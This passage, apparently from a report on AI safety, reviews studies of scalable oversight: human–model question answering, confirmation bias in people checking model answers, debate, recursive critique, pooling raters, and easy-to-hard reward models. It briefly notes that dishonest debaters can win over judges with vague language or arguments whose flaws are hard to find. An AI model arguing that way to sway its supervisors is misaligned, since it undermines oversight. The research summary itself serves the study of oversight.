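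In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version in which people could question a chatbot before answering. One task used exam questions from many subjects, and the other used questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with five minutes to answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Exam questions | Questions about a story |
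|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, at its best | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Pooled answers of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |

Each task had only five participants, and the researchers left out one from each because that person did better alone than the model. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, but people supervising a model on unsolved problems would have no right answers to see.

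A later analysis, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), suggests a less encouraging reason for the result. It found that on the exam questions, people were less likely to be right after a longer conversation with the model. They may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy helps less as models learn more, because people then know fewer things that the model doesn't.

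Recchia and colleagues chose questions that people knew little about, on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored higher by accepting every answer the model gave.

In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Their research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who finds that three of the model's claims are true may also trust a fourth, more important claim.

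Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check that the model had written. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. A separate group of ten, who did their research without seeing any AI answer, were also right 73% of the time. Two of these ten beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. The group was too small to show that people judge better without AI, but seeing the answer first clearly wasn't much help.

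### Debate and critique

A judge can hear arguments for both sides instead of a single answer. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, some participants read the model's case for each answer before questioning it. They were 73% accurate overall, about the same as the model, while the other participants were 69% accurate. The benefit came mainly on questions the model got wrong, where a supervisor is most useful. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

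Other experiments have found that judges do better with a debate than with a single AI adviser, but in many of them, researchers told the adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time. An adviser that chooses its own side is usually right, so it is harder to improve on. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with debate or any similar method than with a modern model that chose its own side. AISI also points to earlier experiments with human debaters, where dishonest debaters could win with vague language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

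A judge can also read criticism of an answer, and then criticism of that criticism. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 graduates in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. On school mathematics questions, people working alone were right 66% of the time. People who compared solutions from two others were right 83% of the time, and people who also compared two critiques of those solutions were right 91% of the time.

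Some of this improvement came from having more people work on each question. Reaching 91% took about as much effort as having five people solve each question separately and vote, which gave 82%. So the critiques accounted for about nine of the 25 percentage points gained.

The method was less dependable when people judged AI. On harder mathematics questions, people working alone were right 44% of the time, and the larger of two models was right 63% of the time. People who compared the model's solutions reached 69%, and those who also read its critiques reached 70%. With one more level of critiques, accuracy fell to 66%. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that adding levels would keep helping. Encouragingly, people with the model's help did better than the model alone, unlike those in Recchia and colleagues' first study. The two studies used different tasks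 and models, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to the critiques.

### Pooling raters

AISI suggests pooling the judgements of several raters and giving more weight to confident ones. Bowman and colleagues did this by multiplying the raters' probabilities for each answer. Suppose one rater is 90% sure of answer A, while two others are each 60% sure of B. The product is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for B, so the method selects A even though most raters chose B.

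This makes sense if confident raters are more often right and their errors are independent. If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, the majority will be right 78% of the time. If all three consult the same model and accept the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. If they share a misconception and are each right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 35% of the time even if they vote independently.

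Confidence can make this worse, since the freelancers' research made them surer of wrong answers as well as right ones. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, when the pooled confidence in an exam answer was 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time. AISI's other suggestion is to give less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. This would help, but it requires some questions with known answers. AISI also proposes letting raters discuss their choices first. Discussion helped the genetics students, though they could compare reasons and their question had a definite answer.

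### Learning to judge on easier problems

OpenAI's training on easy chess puzzles didn't help its models with the hardest ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead used easy problems to train a reward model, which scores solutions. Their mathematics problems had five levels of difficulty. They trained the reward model on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, partly by teaching it to mark each step right or wrong, and then had it score solutions to problems from all five levels.

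The judge remained useful on harder problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the judge's scores answered 34.0% of a mixed test correctly. Similar models trained only on solutions to easy problems scored 20% or 30%, depending on the solutions used. Training with the judge could also work better than training on correct answers to problems of every level. A 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% when it generated 1,024 solutions to each problem and the judge helped choose among the answers. Taking the most common of 256 answers gave 46.0%, though part of the difference may come from the number of attempts.

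These scores are low by current standards, but the reason the method worked may still apply. A hard competition problem consists largely of the same kinds of step as an easy one, so a judge that can recognise a bad step in an easy problem can often recognise one in a hard problem. This is much less likely to be true of a business plan or a new scientific theory, where every step may look reasonable and the mistake may be something the writer left out.

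Sun and colleagues could also look up the answers to the hard problems and see that their judge still worked. Developers who use such a judge on work that nobody can check won't have answers to compare against. They could train it on levels 1 and 2 and test it on level 3, and then on the hardest problems that people can still solve with a lot of time. If its accuracy falls steadily as the problems get harder, they can estimate where it will become useless. If it fails suddenly at some higher level, they may not be able to predict that from tests on easier problems.
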